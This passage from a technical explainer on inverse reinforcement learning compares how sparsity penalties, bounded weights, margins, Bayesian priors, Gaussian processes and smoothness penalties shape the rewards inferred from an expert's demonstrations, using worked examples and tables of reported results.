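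3.5R₃ − 3R₁ − 0.5R₂.

The coefficient of R₂ is negative even though the expert passes through state 2. A reward there makes the first move more attractive, but also makes it more attractive to go back to state 1 and pass through state 2 again, and this second effect counts in two states.

With rewards between −1 and 1, the programme has these solutions:

| λ | Reward (R₁, R₂, R₃) | Gaps in states 1, 2 and 3 | Summed gap | Sum of absolute rewards |
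|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | (−1, −1, 1) | 1, 3, 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.5 to 3 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 6.5 | 2 |
| 3 to 3.5 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| above 3.5 | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under each of the first three rewards, the expert's action is strictly best in every state, but the rewards imply different motives. Under the first, the expert dislikes states 1 and 2 and likes state 3, while under the third it cares only about reaching state 3.

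### Exact zeros and the need for a bound

Each entry of the reward disappears when λ passes the size of its coefficient. Moving R₂ from 0 to −0.1 adds 0.05 to the summed gap and costs 0.1λ, so the move is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.5. The cost per unit is the same however small the entry is. A squared penalty behaves differently, because its cost per unit shrinks to nothing near zero. At λ = 10, a sum-of-squares penalty gives the reward (−0.15, −0.025, 0.175), and no finite λ makes any entry exactly zero. (In Bayesian terms, the absolute-value penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero.)

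The penalty does not determine the size of the entries that remain, because doubling R doubles both the penalty and the summed gap. If any reward scores above 0, scaling it up raises its score, so only the bound R_max limits its size. This is why the entries in the table jump straight from 1 or −1 to 0 instead of shrinking gradually. A bound of 100 would give the same solutions multiplied by 100. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, by Hao Zhu, Yuan Zhang and Joschka Boedecker, therefore advises users to pick any positive bound, since it does not affect which entries are non-zero.

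### The critical penalty strength

Fischer reports that Ng and Russell observed the solution jumping to zero at some threshold value of λ. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for a value of λ that is always large enough to make the zero reward optimal. Their proof uses the subdifferential, the set of slopes that a function with corners can have at a point. The same argument works with weighted averages.

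Write S(R) for the summed gap. In each state, the gap is the smallest of several linear functions of R, one for each alternative action. Choose weights for the alternatives that are not negative and add up to 1, and average the linear functions with those weights. A minimum is never larger than an average, so adding the averages over all states gives a vector z with

S(R) ≤ z · R for every R.

The inner product z · R is at most the largest absolute entry of z times the sum of absolute rewards. Therefore

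S(R) − λ Σ_i |R_i| ≤ (max_i |z_i| − λ) Σ_i |R_i|.

If λ is at least max_i |z_i|, the right-hand side is never positive. No reward can then beat the zero reward, which scores 0. Different weights give different vectors z, and the one whose largest entry is smallest gives the best result:

λ^max = min over z of max_i |z_i|.

The three-state example has only one alternative action, so the only possible vector is z = (−3, −0.5, 3.5) and λ^max = 3.5, as in the table.

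If the programme omits the optimality condition, λ^max is the exact threshold. By a minimax argument, it equals the largest summed gap of any reward whose absolute values add up to 1. A reward that achieves this gap scores above 0 for any smaller λ. But that reward may violate the optimality condition, so the true threshold can be lower when the programme includes it.

In one example, an expert alternates between states 1 and 2, and moves from state 3 to state 2. The alternative is to stay in states 1 and 2, and to move from state 3 to state 1. The three gaps are V₂ − V₁, V₁ − V₂ and V₂ − V₁. With γ = 0.5, they add up to (2/3)(R₂ − R₁), so λ^max = 2/3. But the first two gaps can both be non-negative only if V₁ = V₂, which requires R₁ = R₂ and makes the summed gap 0. The true threshold is therefore 0, and any positive λ gives the zero reward.

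### Results on a gridworld

Zhu and colleagues test the programme on a 16×16 grid. The agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, and at each step a random action replaces the chosen one with 10% probability. The programme receives the optimal action for all 256 states, with λ = 2 and a bound of 100.

The cosine similarity between the recovered reward and the true one is 0.85. It is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional, and about 0 for unrelated lists with as many negative as positive values. Unrelated lists of positive numbers can score much higher. Two long lists of uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1 score about 0.75, so the result is hard to judge without knowing how the rewards were scaled before the comparison.

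The optimal policy for the recovered reward matches the expert's action in 94% of states. The programme only allows rewards that make the expert optimal, so the mismatches in the other 6% must come from ties or rounding errors. In a tie, another action is as good as the expert's, and a planner may choose it instead.

The solver took 1.65 seconds on a desktop processor. According to the paper, other IRL algorithms usually need minutes on a grid of similar size. Because the problem is convex, repeated runs also reach the same optimal score. This matters to the neuroscientists and psychologists who are part of the paper's intended audience, because they may base later experiments on an animal's estimated reward. A method that stops at different local optima would give them inconsistent starting points.

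### Choosing λ just below the critical value

Ng and Russell recommended setting λ just below the threshold to get the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues automate this with a bisection search. Their code solves the programme at the midpoint of a range of λ values, keeps the upper half if the solution is non-zero and the lower half if it is zero, and repeats until the range is narrow enough. Slides from the Reinforcement Learning Journal Club (2025) recommend setting λ to λ^max itself. In the three-state example, though, (0, 0, 1) and the zero reward score the same when λ is exactly 3.5, so a solver could return either.

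Following this advice requires no extra data and gives the researcher a short hypothesis about what the expert wants. Near the threshold, the programme picks the reward with the largest summed gap per unit of absolute reward. This reward is often very sparse, but it may not have the fewest possible non-zero entries, because the penalty sums the entries' absolute values instead of counting the non-zero ones.

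The ranking by gap per unit depends on features of the task that have little to do with the expert's motives. For a general discount factor, the summed gap in the three-state example is

−3R₁ + (1 − 3γ)R₂ + (2 + 3γ)R₃.

At γ = 0.5, R₃ has the largest coefficient, and the reward just below the threshold is (0, 0, 1). At γ = 0.2, the coefficients are −3, 0.4 and 2.6, so the reward just below the threshold is (−1, 0, 0). The expert's behaviour is identical in both cases, but the explanation changes from seeking state 3 to avoiding state 1. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, introduce IRL with the same ambiguity, in which someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

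The published search code avoids this reversal by requiring non-negative rewards, which rules out (−1, 0, 0). This restriction is an assumption about the expert. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the gaps unchanged, so any reward has a non-negative equivalent, but (−1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 1, 1), which is less sparse.

A λ near the threshold can also discard rewards that matter when the environment changes. Suppose the true reward is (−1, 0, 1) and someone blocks the way to state 3. An agent with the true reward would rather wait in state 2 than in state 1, but an agent with the reward (0, 0, 1) would be indifferent.

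There is little evidence for the advice. Zhu and colleagues set λ to 2 in the gridworld and to 0.5 in their other experiment, without relating either value to the threshold. Tests in this field also tend to favour sparsity. For example, The Gradient reproduces a reward function from Ng and Russell's experiments in which only one state has a reward. A strong penalty does well when the true reward is that simple.

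Solving the programme for a range of λ is more informative than solving it once near the threshold. In the three-state example at γ = 0.5, doing so shows that R₂ contributes little and that R₁ and R₃ contribute almost equally, but it does not show which explanation is true. Statistical criteria, such as how well a reward predicts new demonstrations, can help decide only if the candidate rewards make different predictions.

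### Requiring a minimum gap

The same penalty can also work without λ. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) minimises the sum of absolute rewards subject to a gap of at least 1 in every state. This constraint rules out the zero reward, and the minimisation limits the size of the reward, so no separate bound is needed.

In the three-state example with γ = 0.5, Komanduru and Honorio's solution is (−1, 0, 0), which makes every gap exactly 1. The reward (0, 0, 1) has a gap of only 0.5 in state 1, so it would have to double to (0, 0, 2), which has twice the penalty of (−1, 0, 0). Ng and Russell's programme with λ just below 3.5 gives (0, 0, 1). Both methods penalise absolute values and produce a reward with a single non-zero entry, but in the first solution the expert is avoiding the first state, and in the second it is seeking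 the third. The solutions differ because Ng and Russell add up the gaps, while Komanduru and Honorio require each one to be large enough.

Komanduru and Honorio's version comes with a guarantee for a learner that has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. Let β, in this guarantee only, be a gap that some reward with absolute values adding up to 1 achieves in every state. Let ε be the largest error in the coefficients that multiply the rewards in the gaps. The proof has three steps:

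1. Multiplying that reward by 1/(β − ε) makes all its estimated gaps at least 1. The learned reward is the smallest one with this property, so its absolute values add up to at most 1/(β − ε).
2. The error in any gap of the learned reward is at most ε times that sum, or ε/(β − ε).
3. The true gaps are therefore at least 1 − ε/(β − ε), which is not negative as long as ε is at most β/2.

The expert is then also optimal for the learned reward under the true transition probabilities. The penalty helps by keeping the reward small, which reduces the effect of estimation errors in the model.

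The number of samples needed for this guarantee grows in proportion to n² log(nk)/β², where k is the number of actions. This bound is cautious, requiring about 76,000 samples for 95% confidence in a task with three states, two actions, γ = 0.5, β = 1 and at least a one-in-three chance of reaching each state. If every reward leaves a tie somewhere, as in the shuttling example, no finite number of samples is enough, because the slightest estimation error can make another action look better than the expert's.

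### Experts with conflicting subgoals

The shuttling expert is an example of a common problem. An animal in an experiment may have to visit one place and then another, and a single reward that depends only on the current state cannot explain both journeys. The linear programme then often returns zero. Zhu and colleagues solve a separate programme for each subgoal:

1. Split the trajectory at the times when the subgoal changes.
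2. For each segment, keep only the states that the expert visited and the transition probabilities between them.
3. Rescale each row of probabilities to add up to 1. If an action only leads to states outside the segment, treat it as leaving the agent where it is.
4. Solve the original programme with these smaller matrices, which gives one reward for each segment.

One test of this uses a version of the video game Snake on a 48×48 grid. Only one state has a reward at a time, and when the snake reaches it, a new reward appears in a random place. The trajectory has 2,022 actions, and the reward changes location 48 times. With λ = 0.5, the state with the highest estimated reward was the correct location in every segment, and the predicted actions matched 94% of the snake's actions. The computation for all the segments took 432 milliseconds in total.

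This test is easier than it sounds because the method was given the times at which the reward moved, which are also the times at which the snake reached its target. Choosing the last state in each segment would therefore find the reward without solving an inverse reinforcement learning problem. A harder test would end the segments before the snake reaches its target, or require the method to find when the reward moves.

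Shehab and colleagues address the second difficulty by applying sparsity to changes in the reward over time. They assume the expert is soft-optimal over a fixed number of steps, with a policy that can differ at each step. Many sequences of rewards explain any such policy, so they look for the sequence that changes least often. They don't limit the number of non-zero entries in the reward at any one step.

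Counting non-zero entries generally leads to a problem that is hard to solve exactly, which is one reason to penalise absolute values instead. Here, however, Shehab and colleagues prove that a greedy algorithm finds the minimum number of reward changes in polynomial time. The algorithm starts at the last step and extends an interval backwards for as long as a single reward can explain the policy throughout, then starts a new interval and repeats. Stopping early never reduces the number of changes, because a reward that explains an interval also explains every shorter interval within it. The method requires the expert's action probabilities at every state and time step, or estimates of them, which is much more than one trajectory provides.

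### Learning from sampled trajectories

Ng and Russell's other algorithms deal with less complete information. In a large or continuous state space, a separate reward for every state is impractical, so they use a weighted sum of known features, with each weight between −1 and 1. It may then happen that no weights except zero make the expert optimal. The optimality condition therefore becomes a soft one: the objective adds up p(x) over a sample of states, where x is the gap, with

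p(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and p(x) = 2x if x < 0.

A violation thus counts double. Fischer notes that Ng and Russell chose the factor of 2 heuristically.

The third algorithm, for sampled trajectories, compares the expert's return from the starting state with the returns of other policies, and it builds up the set of policies as it goes:

1. Estimate the expert's discounted total of each feature by averaging over its trajectories. Start the set of candidate policies with one random policy, and estimate its feature totals by simulation.
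2. Find the weights that maximise the sum of p(expert's return − candidate's return) over the candidates in the set. Returns are linear in the weights, so this is a linear programme.
3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the resulting reward.
4. Add this policy to the set, estimate its feature totals, and go back to step 2. Stop when the reward is satisfactory or after a set number of rounds.

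Each round adds the policy that is optimal under the current reward. If that policy behaves differently from the expert, the next reward has to account for the difference.

The earlier one-step task, in which the expert chose A eight times, B twice and C never, illustrates the process. Suppose each choice has its own reward between −1 and 1, and the first candidate policy always chooses B. The expert's return minus the candidate's is 0.8(r_A − r_B), so the solution is r_A = 1 and r_B = −1. Nothing constrains r_C yet. If the solver returns r_C = 1, then always choosing C is among the best policies, and the algorithm may add it to the set. The objective becomes 1.6r_A − 0.6r_B − r_C, and the solution is now (1, −1, −1). The best policy for this reward always chooses A, and adding it leaves the reward unchanged, so the process converges.

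The expert earns less than this last candidate because it sometimes chose B, and the factor in p determines how much that shortfall counts. Any factor above 3 would give a final reward of (1, 1, −1), which makes B as good as A, while a factor of 2 makes B as bad as C. The demonstrations support neither conclusion, since the expert chose B less often than A but more often than C.

This version has no absolute-value penalty, so only the limits on the weights restrict the reward. All three entries in the example are non-zero. The Brown University slides call the algorithm impractical but an important first step.

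## Other measures of complexity: bounded weights, margins and priors

Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories limits the weight of each feature separately. Later methods limit or penalise the weights as a group, or penalise departures from prior beliefs or abrupt changes in the reward over time. These methods define simplicity differently, so they can learn different rewards from the same demonstrations.

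### Bounded weights and feature matching

Abbeel and Ng keep the round-by-round structure but limit the length of the weight vector, √(Σ θ_i²), to at most 1. This limit is equivalent to a penalty that is zero for permitted weights and infinite for all others. Every feature lies between 0 and 1, and μ_π again stands for a policy's expected discounted feature totals. In each round, the learner finds the permitted weights θ that maximise the smallest value of θ · (μ_E − μ_π) over the candidate policies found so far. If this maximum is above a chosen tolerance ε, the learner adds an optimal policy for the reward θ · φ to the candidates and starts another round.

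Finding the weights is the same problem that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, solves to separate two groups of points. The value t is the distance from μ_E to the nearest mixture of the candidates' totals. To follow a mixture, an agent picks one candidate at random at the start and keeps to it. Once t is at most ε, some mixture has totals within ε of the expert's, and for any weights of length at most 1,

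|θ · μ_mix − θ · μ_E| ≤ |θ| × |μ_mix − μ_E| ≤ ε.

The learner's return under the true reward is therefore within ε of the expert's, as long as the true reward is a weighted sum of the features whose weight vector has length at most 1.

The earlier one-step task shows how far the learned rewards can be from the expert's preferences. The expert chose A eight times, B twice and C never, so μ_E = (0.8, 0.2, 0) with one feature per action. Suppose the first candidate always chooses C.

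| Round | Candidates | Weights for A, B and C | Margin t | Best policy for these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0.62, 0.15, −0.77 | 1.30 | always A |
| 2 | C, A | −0.41, 0.82, −0.41 | 0.24 | always B |
| 3 | C, A, B | | 0 | stop |

The final mixture chooses A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, as the expert does. But the weights from round 2 make B the best action and A no better than C, because they reflect what the existing mixture lacks rather than the expert's preferences. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm may not recover the true reward.

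The number of rounds and demonstrations they prove sufficient depends on the number of features k, not on the number of states. For a tolerance ε and a probability of failure of at most δ, 2k ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))² demonstrations are enough. With 15 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 (out of a maximum return of 10) and δ = 0.05, this is about 19,000.

Far fewer demonstrations sufficed in practice. On a 128×128 grid divided into 64 regions, about a tenth of which had rewards, the learner came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. It needed even fewer when Abbeel and Ng restricted the reward to the regions that actually had one, which a real observer could not do with certainty.

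Their other experiment used a simulated highway, where the learner's car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the others. The car can steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features record its lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers then selected a policy for each style by inspection. The table gives some of the weights that produced the selected policies for three styles.

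| Demonstrated style | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer lanes further right | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars | 0.009 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 |

All five learned policies resembled the demonstrations. The aggressive driver was in collision 11.7% of the time and its imitator 13.3%. Most of the weights make sense, such as the near-zero weight on collisions for the driver who ignored other cars. However, the weights for the middle and left lanes are practically equal for the careful driver, who preferred the middle lane. There was no true reward to compare with, and because the policies were chosen by inspection, it is hard to say how much of the success is due to the algorithm.

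Matching the expert also means matching its faults. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, address this by requiring weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. This assumes that more of any feature is never bad. The learner then looks for the policy with the best worst-case advantage over the expert:

max_π min_θ θ · (μ_π − μ_E)

Because the weights add up to 1, the inner minimum is the learner's smallest advantage on any single feature. Suppose the expert's feature totals are (4, 5) and some policy achieves (6, 7). That policy beats the expert by 2 under any allowed weights, so the learner chooses it over matching the expert, whereas Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would aim for (4, 5). The improvement depends on giving each feature the right sign. If the second feature is actually harmful and the true weights are 0.2 and −0.8, the expert's return is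 −3.2 and the learner's is −4.4.

Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it finds an optimal policy for the current weights, then reduces each feature's weight by a factor that depends on how well the policy does on that feature relative to the expert. The number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k in Abbeel and Ng's analysis. The algorithm can also run without an expert if μ_E is set to zero.

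Someone who does not know the signs can add a negative copy of each feature, plus a feature that is always zero. Non-negative weights can then express every reward that Abbeel and Ng allow. But equal weights on a feature and its negative copy cancel, so the worst-case advantage can no longer be above zero. The ability to beat the expert therefore comes entirely from prior knowledge about the features.

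### Maximum margin planning

A single margin treats a near miss and a wild detour alike. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, require a larger margin over policies that differ more from the demonstration, and penalise the squared length of the weight vector. In the notation used here, they choose θ to maximise

(1/n) Σ_i ( J(r_θ, π_i) − max_π [ J(r_θ, π) + L_i(π) ] ) − (λ/2) |θ|².

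Here π_i is the behaviour in demonstration i, and each demonstration can have its own map, start and goal. The loss L_i(π) measures how much a policy π differs from demonstration i, for example by counting the states the policy visits that the expert did not. This loss replaces the entropy term in the penalised problem.

If the expert is imperfect, it may be impossible to satisfy every margin. The method therefore allows violations and subtracts their size, called the slack, from the score. In Ratliff and colleagues' formulation, the objective can include either the slack or its square, and they used the square in their experiments.

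In the three-action task, let the loss be 1 for any choice that differs from the demonstrated one. With ordinary slack, the learned reward for any positive λ up to 0.9 is

(r_A, r_B, r_C) = (0.67, −0.33, −0.33).

Above 0.9, all three values shrink in proportion to 1/λ, without ever reaching zero.

B receives the same reward as C, even though the expert chose B twice. How often the expert chose A hardly matters either. If the expert had chosen A six times and B four times, the reward would be the same for any λ up to 0.3. Squaring the slack partly fixes this. With a very small λ, the gap between A and B is 0.6 for the original expert and 0.2 for the expert who chose A six times, but B and C still tie. The method suits tasks with a correct answer and occasional mistakes better than tasks where the expert has mixed preferences.

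The learner solves the problem with the same kind of loop as other IRL methods, but adds the loss to the current reward before it plans. It can use any fast planner. Ratliff and colleagues used A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths.

They trained the method on satellite images, using one example route at a time. When the example followed the road, the planner kept to roads in a different part of the map, and when the example stayed among trees, the planner did the same there. In a second test, they used laser measurements taken from a helicopter to compare the method with a classifier that predicted the next step directly. The classifier chose the right step 70–85% of the time but produced poor routes, which fits the earlier argument about compounding errors.

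A bound on the method's mistakes gives one reason to keep the weights short. Suppose the learner faces n planning problems in turn and sees the correct route after each, and some weight vector θ* satisfies all the margins. With a well-chosen λ, the total loss grows no faster than |θ*| √(n(1 + ln n)), so the average loss per problem falls towards zero, and it falls sooner when short weights are enough to explain the routes.

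The penalty can also measure distance from a prior guess θ₀ instead of from zero, as |θ − θ₀|². An engineer who already has a workable set of costs can use it as θ₀. Those costs then count as the simplest explanation, and the fit changes them only where the demonstrations justify it.

### Penalties as prior beliefs

The idea of a prior guess has a general form in Bayesian statistics. Let P(r) be the probability that an observer assigns to a reward before seeing the demonstrations D. By Bayes' theorem,

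log P(r | D) = log P(D | r) + log P(r) − log P(D).

The last term does not depend on r, so the most probable reward, or maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, maximises the log-likelihood plus the log-prior, and −log P(r) acts as the penalty.

With an independent Gaussian prior of mean 0 and standard deviation σ for each reward value, −log P(r) is Σ r_i² / (2σ²) plus a constant, which is a squared penalty with λ = 1/(2σ²). A Laplace prior has density exp(−|r_i| / b) / (2b) and gives an absolute-value penalty with λ = 1/b. These values of λ apply when the objective uses the total log-likelihood. If it uses the average over N demonstrations, λ has to be divided by N, so the same prior matters less as data accumulate.

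The three-action task, with β = 1, shows the effect of each prior:

| Prior | r_A | r_B | r_C | Probabilities of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.39 above r_B | undetermined | −∞ | 0.80, 0.20, 0 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 1.06 | −0.12 | −0.94 | 0.69, 0.21, 0.09 |
| Laplace, b = 1 | 1.25 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |

Both priors give C a finite reward, unlike the unpenalised fit. They also fix the level of the rewards, which the demonstrations do not determine. The Laplace prior sets r_B to exactly zero.

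Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed this approach for tasks with many steps. In their model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and α expresses confidence in the expert. They suggest matching the prior to the task:

- A uniform prior suits an observer with no opinion beyond the possible range of rewards.
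- A Gaussian or Laplace prior suits tasks in which most states have negligible rewards.
- A Beta prior with peaks at both ends of the range suits planning tasks, where most states are worth little and a few are goals.
- An Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, can favour similar rewards in neighbouring states.

The Beta prior corresponds to the penalty ½ log x + ½ log(1 − x) for each state, where x is the reward as a fraction of its maximum. This penalty is highest at x = ½ and falls towards either end. It is therefore not convex, and the problem can have several local optima. Ramachandran and Amir tested the Ising prior on simulated adventure games, where values such as that of having unlocked a door change little between similar situations. The Ising prior recovered the rewards more accurately than the uninformed priors did.

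They also state that Ng and Russell's linear programme gives the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. The penalties correspond, but the fit terms match only loosely, because the logarithm of a normalised probability cannot exceed zero, while Ng and Russell's summed gap grows without limit as the reward is scaled up.

Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the correspondence by making the likelihood proportional to exp(βf), where f is any measure of fit and β is here only a scaling factor. If f is the fit term G without entropy, a Gaussian prior gives maximum margin planning without its loss function. Maximum entropy IRL corresponds to a uniform prior, which adds no penalty. Expressing these methods as likelihoods and priors reveals their hidden assumptions, although exp(βG) need not be the probability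 of the data under any model of the expert.

### The full posterior and the most probable reward

A MAP estimate keeps only the peak of the posterior, the distribution P(r | D) over all rewards. Ramachandran and Amir give a four-state example in which a high reward in any of three states would explain the expert's policy. The posterior assigns a probability to each explanation, while a MAP estimate gives only one.

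The discarded explanations can matter when the environment changes. In the three-state example from the previous section, suppose the posterior is split equally between the rewards (0, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 0), so the expert either seeks state 3 or avoids state 1. If state 3 becomes unreachable, an agent optimising only the first reward is indifferent between states 1 and 2. An agent optimising the average reward, (−0.5, 0, 0.5), waits in state 2, which is at least as good as state 1 under both explanations.

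Ramachandran and Amir prove that, for any posterior over rewards, the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward has the highest expected return. This holds because the return of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average return over the posterior equals its return under the mean reward.

Choi and Kim nevertheless prefer the MAP estimate, because the mean also averages over rewards that conflict with the demonstrations. In their example, five states form a chain. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the other returns it to the left end. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. The expert always tries to move right, but an agent that optimises the posterior mean reward stays at the left end.

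That example favours the MAP estimate because the prior is a wide Gaussian centred on the true rewards but cut off at 0 and 1. Its peak is therefore at the true rewards, while its mean is about 0.47 for the left end and 0.54 for the right. But Choi and Kim also tried a uniform prior, and the MAP reward still led to the correct policy while the posterior mean led to errors in two states.

The two arguments are compatible. The policy with the highest expected return can differ from the demonstrated policy if the observer still gives substantial probability to rewards under which the expert made mistakes. Whether the difference is desirable depends on how much the observer trusts the prior and the model of the expert.

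Choi and Kim compared the methods directly in gridworld experiments. The table gives results averaged over ten sets of demonstrations on a 24×24 grid with 36 features. The last column is the return, measured under the true reward, that an agent loses by planning with the learned reward.

| Method | Distance from the true weights | Lost return |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL | 6.05 | 0.33 |
| Maximum margin planning | 0.85 | 10.74 |
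| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 3.27 | 1.38 |
| MAP estimate, uniform prior | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| Posterior mean, Gaussian prior | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| MAP estimate, Gaussian prior | 0.83 | 0.16 |

Methods that recover the weights more accurately do not necessarily produce better policies. Maximum margin planning has one of the smallest weight errors but by far the worst policy, which Choi and Kim attribute to the small amount of data. Maximum entropy IRL has one of the best policies despite having the largest weight error. Since the true weights were drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance 0.1, guessing zero for all of them would give a distance of about 1.9. Much of the apparent accuracy of the penalised methods may therefore come from keeping the weights small.

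The true weights were drawn from the Gaussian prior, an advantage no real observer has. With this prior, the MAP estimate beat the posterior mean on both measures in all four settings that allowed a comparison. With the uniform prior, the MAP estimate had the better policy in three of the four settings, but the posterior mean was closer to the true weights in all four.

Computation often determines whether researchers sample the posterior over rewards or search for its maximum, the MAP estimate. The posterior has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir sample it by taking small random steps from one reward to the next, checking at each step whether the optimal policy has changed. How and Michini, in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, describe this algorithm as too inefficient even for problems of moderate size. Choi and Kim report no results for it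 with 576 or more features, while their search for the MAP estimate handled 1,024.

### Similar states, similar rewards

All the priors so far, apart from the Ising prior, treat each weight or state independently. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use a prior over whole functions of the features. In a Gaussian process, the rewards at any set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. Their covariance depends on how similar the points' features x and x′ are:

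k(x, x′) = v exp( −½ Σ_k Λ_k (x_k − x′_k)² )

The number v sets the overall variance, and Λ_k sets the relevance of feature k. If Λ_k is zero, the reward ignores that feature. For reward values u at a set of points with covariance matrix K, the log-prior is

−½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log |K| + constant.

The first term is a squared penalty that accounts for similarity between states. Suppose two states each have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9. The penalty is 0.53 for rewards of 1 and 1, and 10 for rewards of 1 and −1. If the states were unrelated, the penalty would be 1 for both pairs. A simple reward therefore assigns similar values to similar states, and it need not be small or sparse.

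The method learns the relevance values along with the reward, which brings back a form of the degenerate solution. If every Λ_k shrinks to zero, all states become identical and the term −½ log |K| grows without limit. If the reward also shrinks to zero, the other terms stay finite, so the score can rise without limit while the reward explains nothing. Levine and colleagues prevent this with a penalty that becomes very large when two points are almost perfectly correlated. Another penalty, Σ log(Λ_k + 1), helps the method ignore irrelevant features.

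They tested the method on 32×32 grids containing coloured objects. States near objects of both of two particular colours had a positive reward, states near only one of them had a negative reward, and the other colours were irrelevant. With 16 or more demonstrations, the learned reward produced behaviour as good as the true reward did, including on new grids with the objects rearranged. Maximum entropy IRL did worse, even with a Laplace prior to remove irrelevant features, because no weighted sum of the features could express the true reward.

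One driving task rewarded going fast except near police vehicles. The Gaussian process was only slightly better than the alternatives on the training roads (with discrete features) but much better on new ones. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for weighted sums, and expect little advantage when someone already has the right features. The search can also get stuck in local optima. A Gaussian process estimates its own uncertainty, but the method uses only the mean. They suggest that the uncertainty could help an agent avoid states with doubtful rewards, or show the expert where more demonstrations would be useful.

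### Smoothness along trajectories

A neural network can represent complicated rewards without hand-made features, but the size of its parameters is a poor measure of the reward's complexity. For example, a small network might multiply its input by one parameter and then by another. It computes the same function with parameters (1, 1) as with (10, 0.1), but their squared lengths are 2 and about 100. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) make the related point that different parameters can have drastically different effects on the output. They learn costs with up to about 16,000 parameters and penalise how the cost changes over time instead of the size of the parameters.

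Let c_t be the cost of the state at time t. One penalty adds up the squared changes in slope along both demonstrated and sampled trajectories:

Σ_t [ (c_{t+1} − c_t) − (c_t − c_{t−1}) ]²

Costs of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 fall at a constant rate, so their penalty is zero. If the middle value is 3 instead of 6, the changes in slope are −3, 6 and −3, and the penalty is 54. By this measure, a cost is simple if it changes at a constant rate, whatever its size.

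The other penalty is for tasks that consist of reaching a goal, and applies only to the demonstrations:

Σ_t [ max(0, c_t − c_{t−1} − 1) ]²

Finn and colleagues say it is meant to make the cost fall at every step, but the printed formula penalises only rises of more than 1.

They tested the penalties by removing one at a time in two simulated tasks, each started in two ways. Without the smoothness penalty, results were significantly worse in all four settings, and a simulated arm could no longer insert a peg into a hole. The progress penalty helped in three of the four.

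Finn and colleagues also used both penalties on a real robot. In every trial, the robot put a plate into a dish rack without breaking it. It also poured 84.7% of the almonds into the target cup. An earlier IRL method with the same kind of network and the same penalties scored 0% on the plate task and 10% on the almond task, so the penalties were not enough on their own.

Smoothness also did not make the costs reliable in new situations. The 84.7% came from policies that the robot trained while still adjusting the cost for the new cup position. When it trained a policy from scratch with the finished cost, the figure fell to 34%. The penalty only affects states on the trajectories, so the cost can be wrong elsewhere. It also discourages sudden changes in cost that a task may need, such as a sharp rise when a plate touches the rack too hard.

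The penalty also depends on the time step. Halving the step divides each change in slope of a smooth cost by about four and its square by about 16, but doubles the number of terms. The penalty for the same cost therefore falls to about an eighth, so a λ tuned at 20 measurements per second is too weak at 40.

### Rescaling a feature

Units cause the same problem for penalties on weights. Suppose a driver chooses a route that is 1 kilometre shorter and has 2 fewer turns than the alternative. An observer looks for the smallest weights on distance and turns that give the chosen route an advantage of at least 1. The table shows the result for two penalties and two units of distance.

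| Penalty | Unit of distance | Penalty per unit of distance | Penalty per turn | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | kilometre | 0 | 0.5 | avoiding turns |
| Absolute value | metre | 0.001 | 0 | saving distance |
| Squared | kilometre | 0.2 | 0.4 | mostly avoiding turns |
| Squared | metre | 0.001 | 0.000002 | saving distance |

In the third and fourth columns, "penalty" means the amount the learned reward deducts. The driver's behaviour is the same in every row, but the rewards rank new choices differently. If another route is half a kilometre longer and has 3 fewer turns, the rewards learned in kilometres score it higher and those learned in metres do not.

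The change of unit makes the numbers for distance 1,000 times larger, so a weight 1,000 times smaller has the same effect on behaviour. The regulariser treats that smaller weight as simpler. In Bayesian terms, a prior with the same standard deviation for every weight expresses a belief about how much distance matters compared with turns, and changing the unit changes that belief.

Abbeel and Ng's requirement that features lie between 0 and 1 removes the dependence on units but introduces a dependence on range, because one very long route in the data would compress the differences between all the others. The Gaussian process method learns a scale for each feature, which reduces the problem, but its penalty on the relevance values still depends on the units. Where possible, a person who understands the task should choose the scales, for example by judging how many turns a driver would accept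 to save a kilometre.

| Limit or penalty | What counts as simple | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
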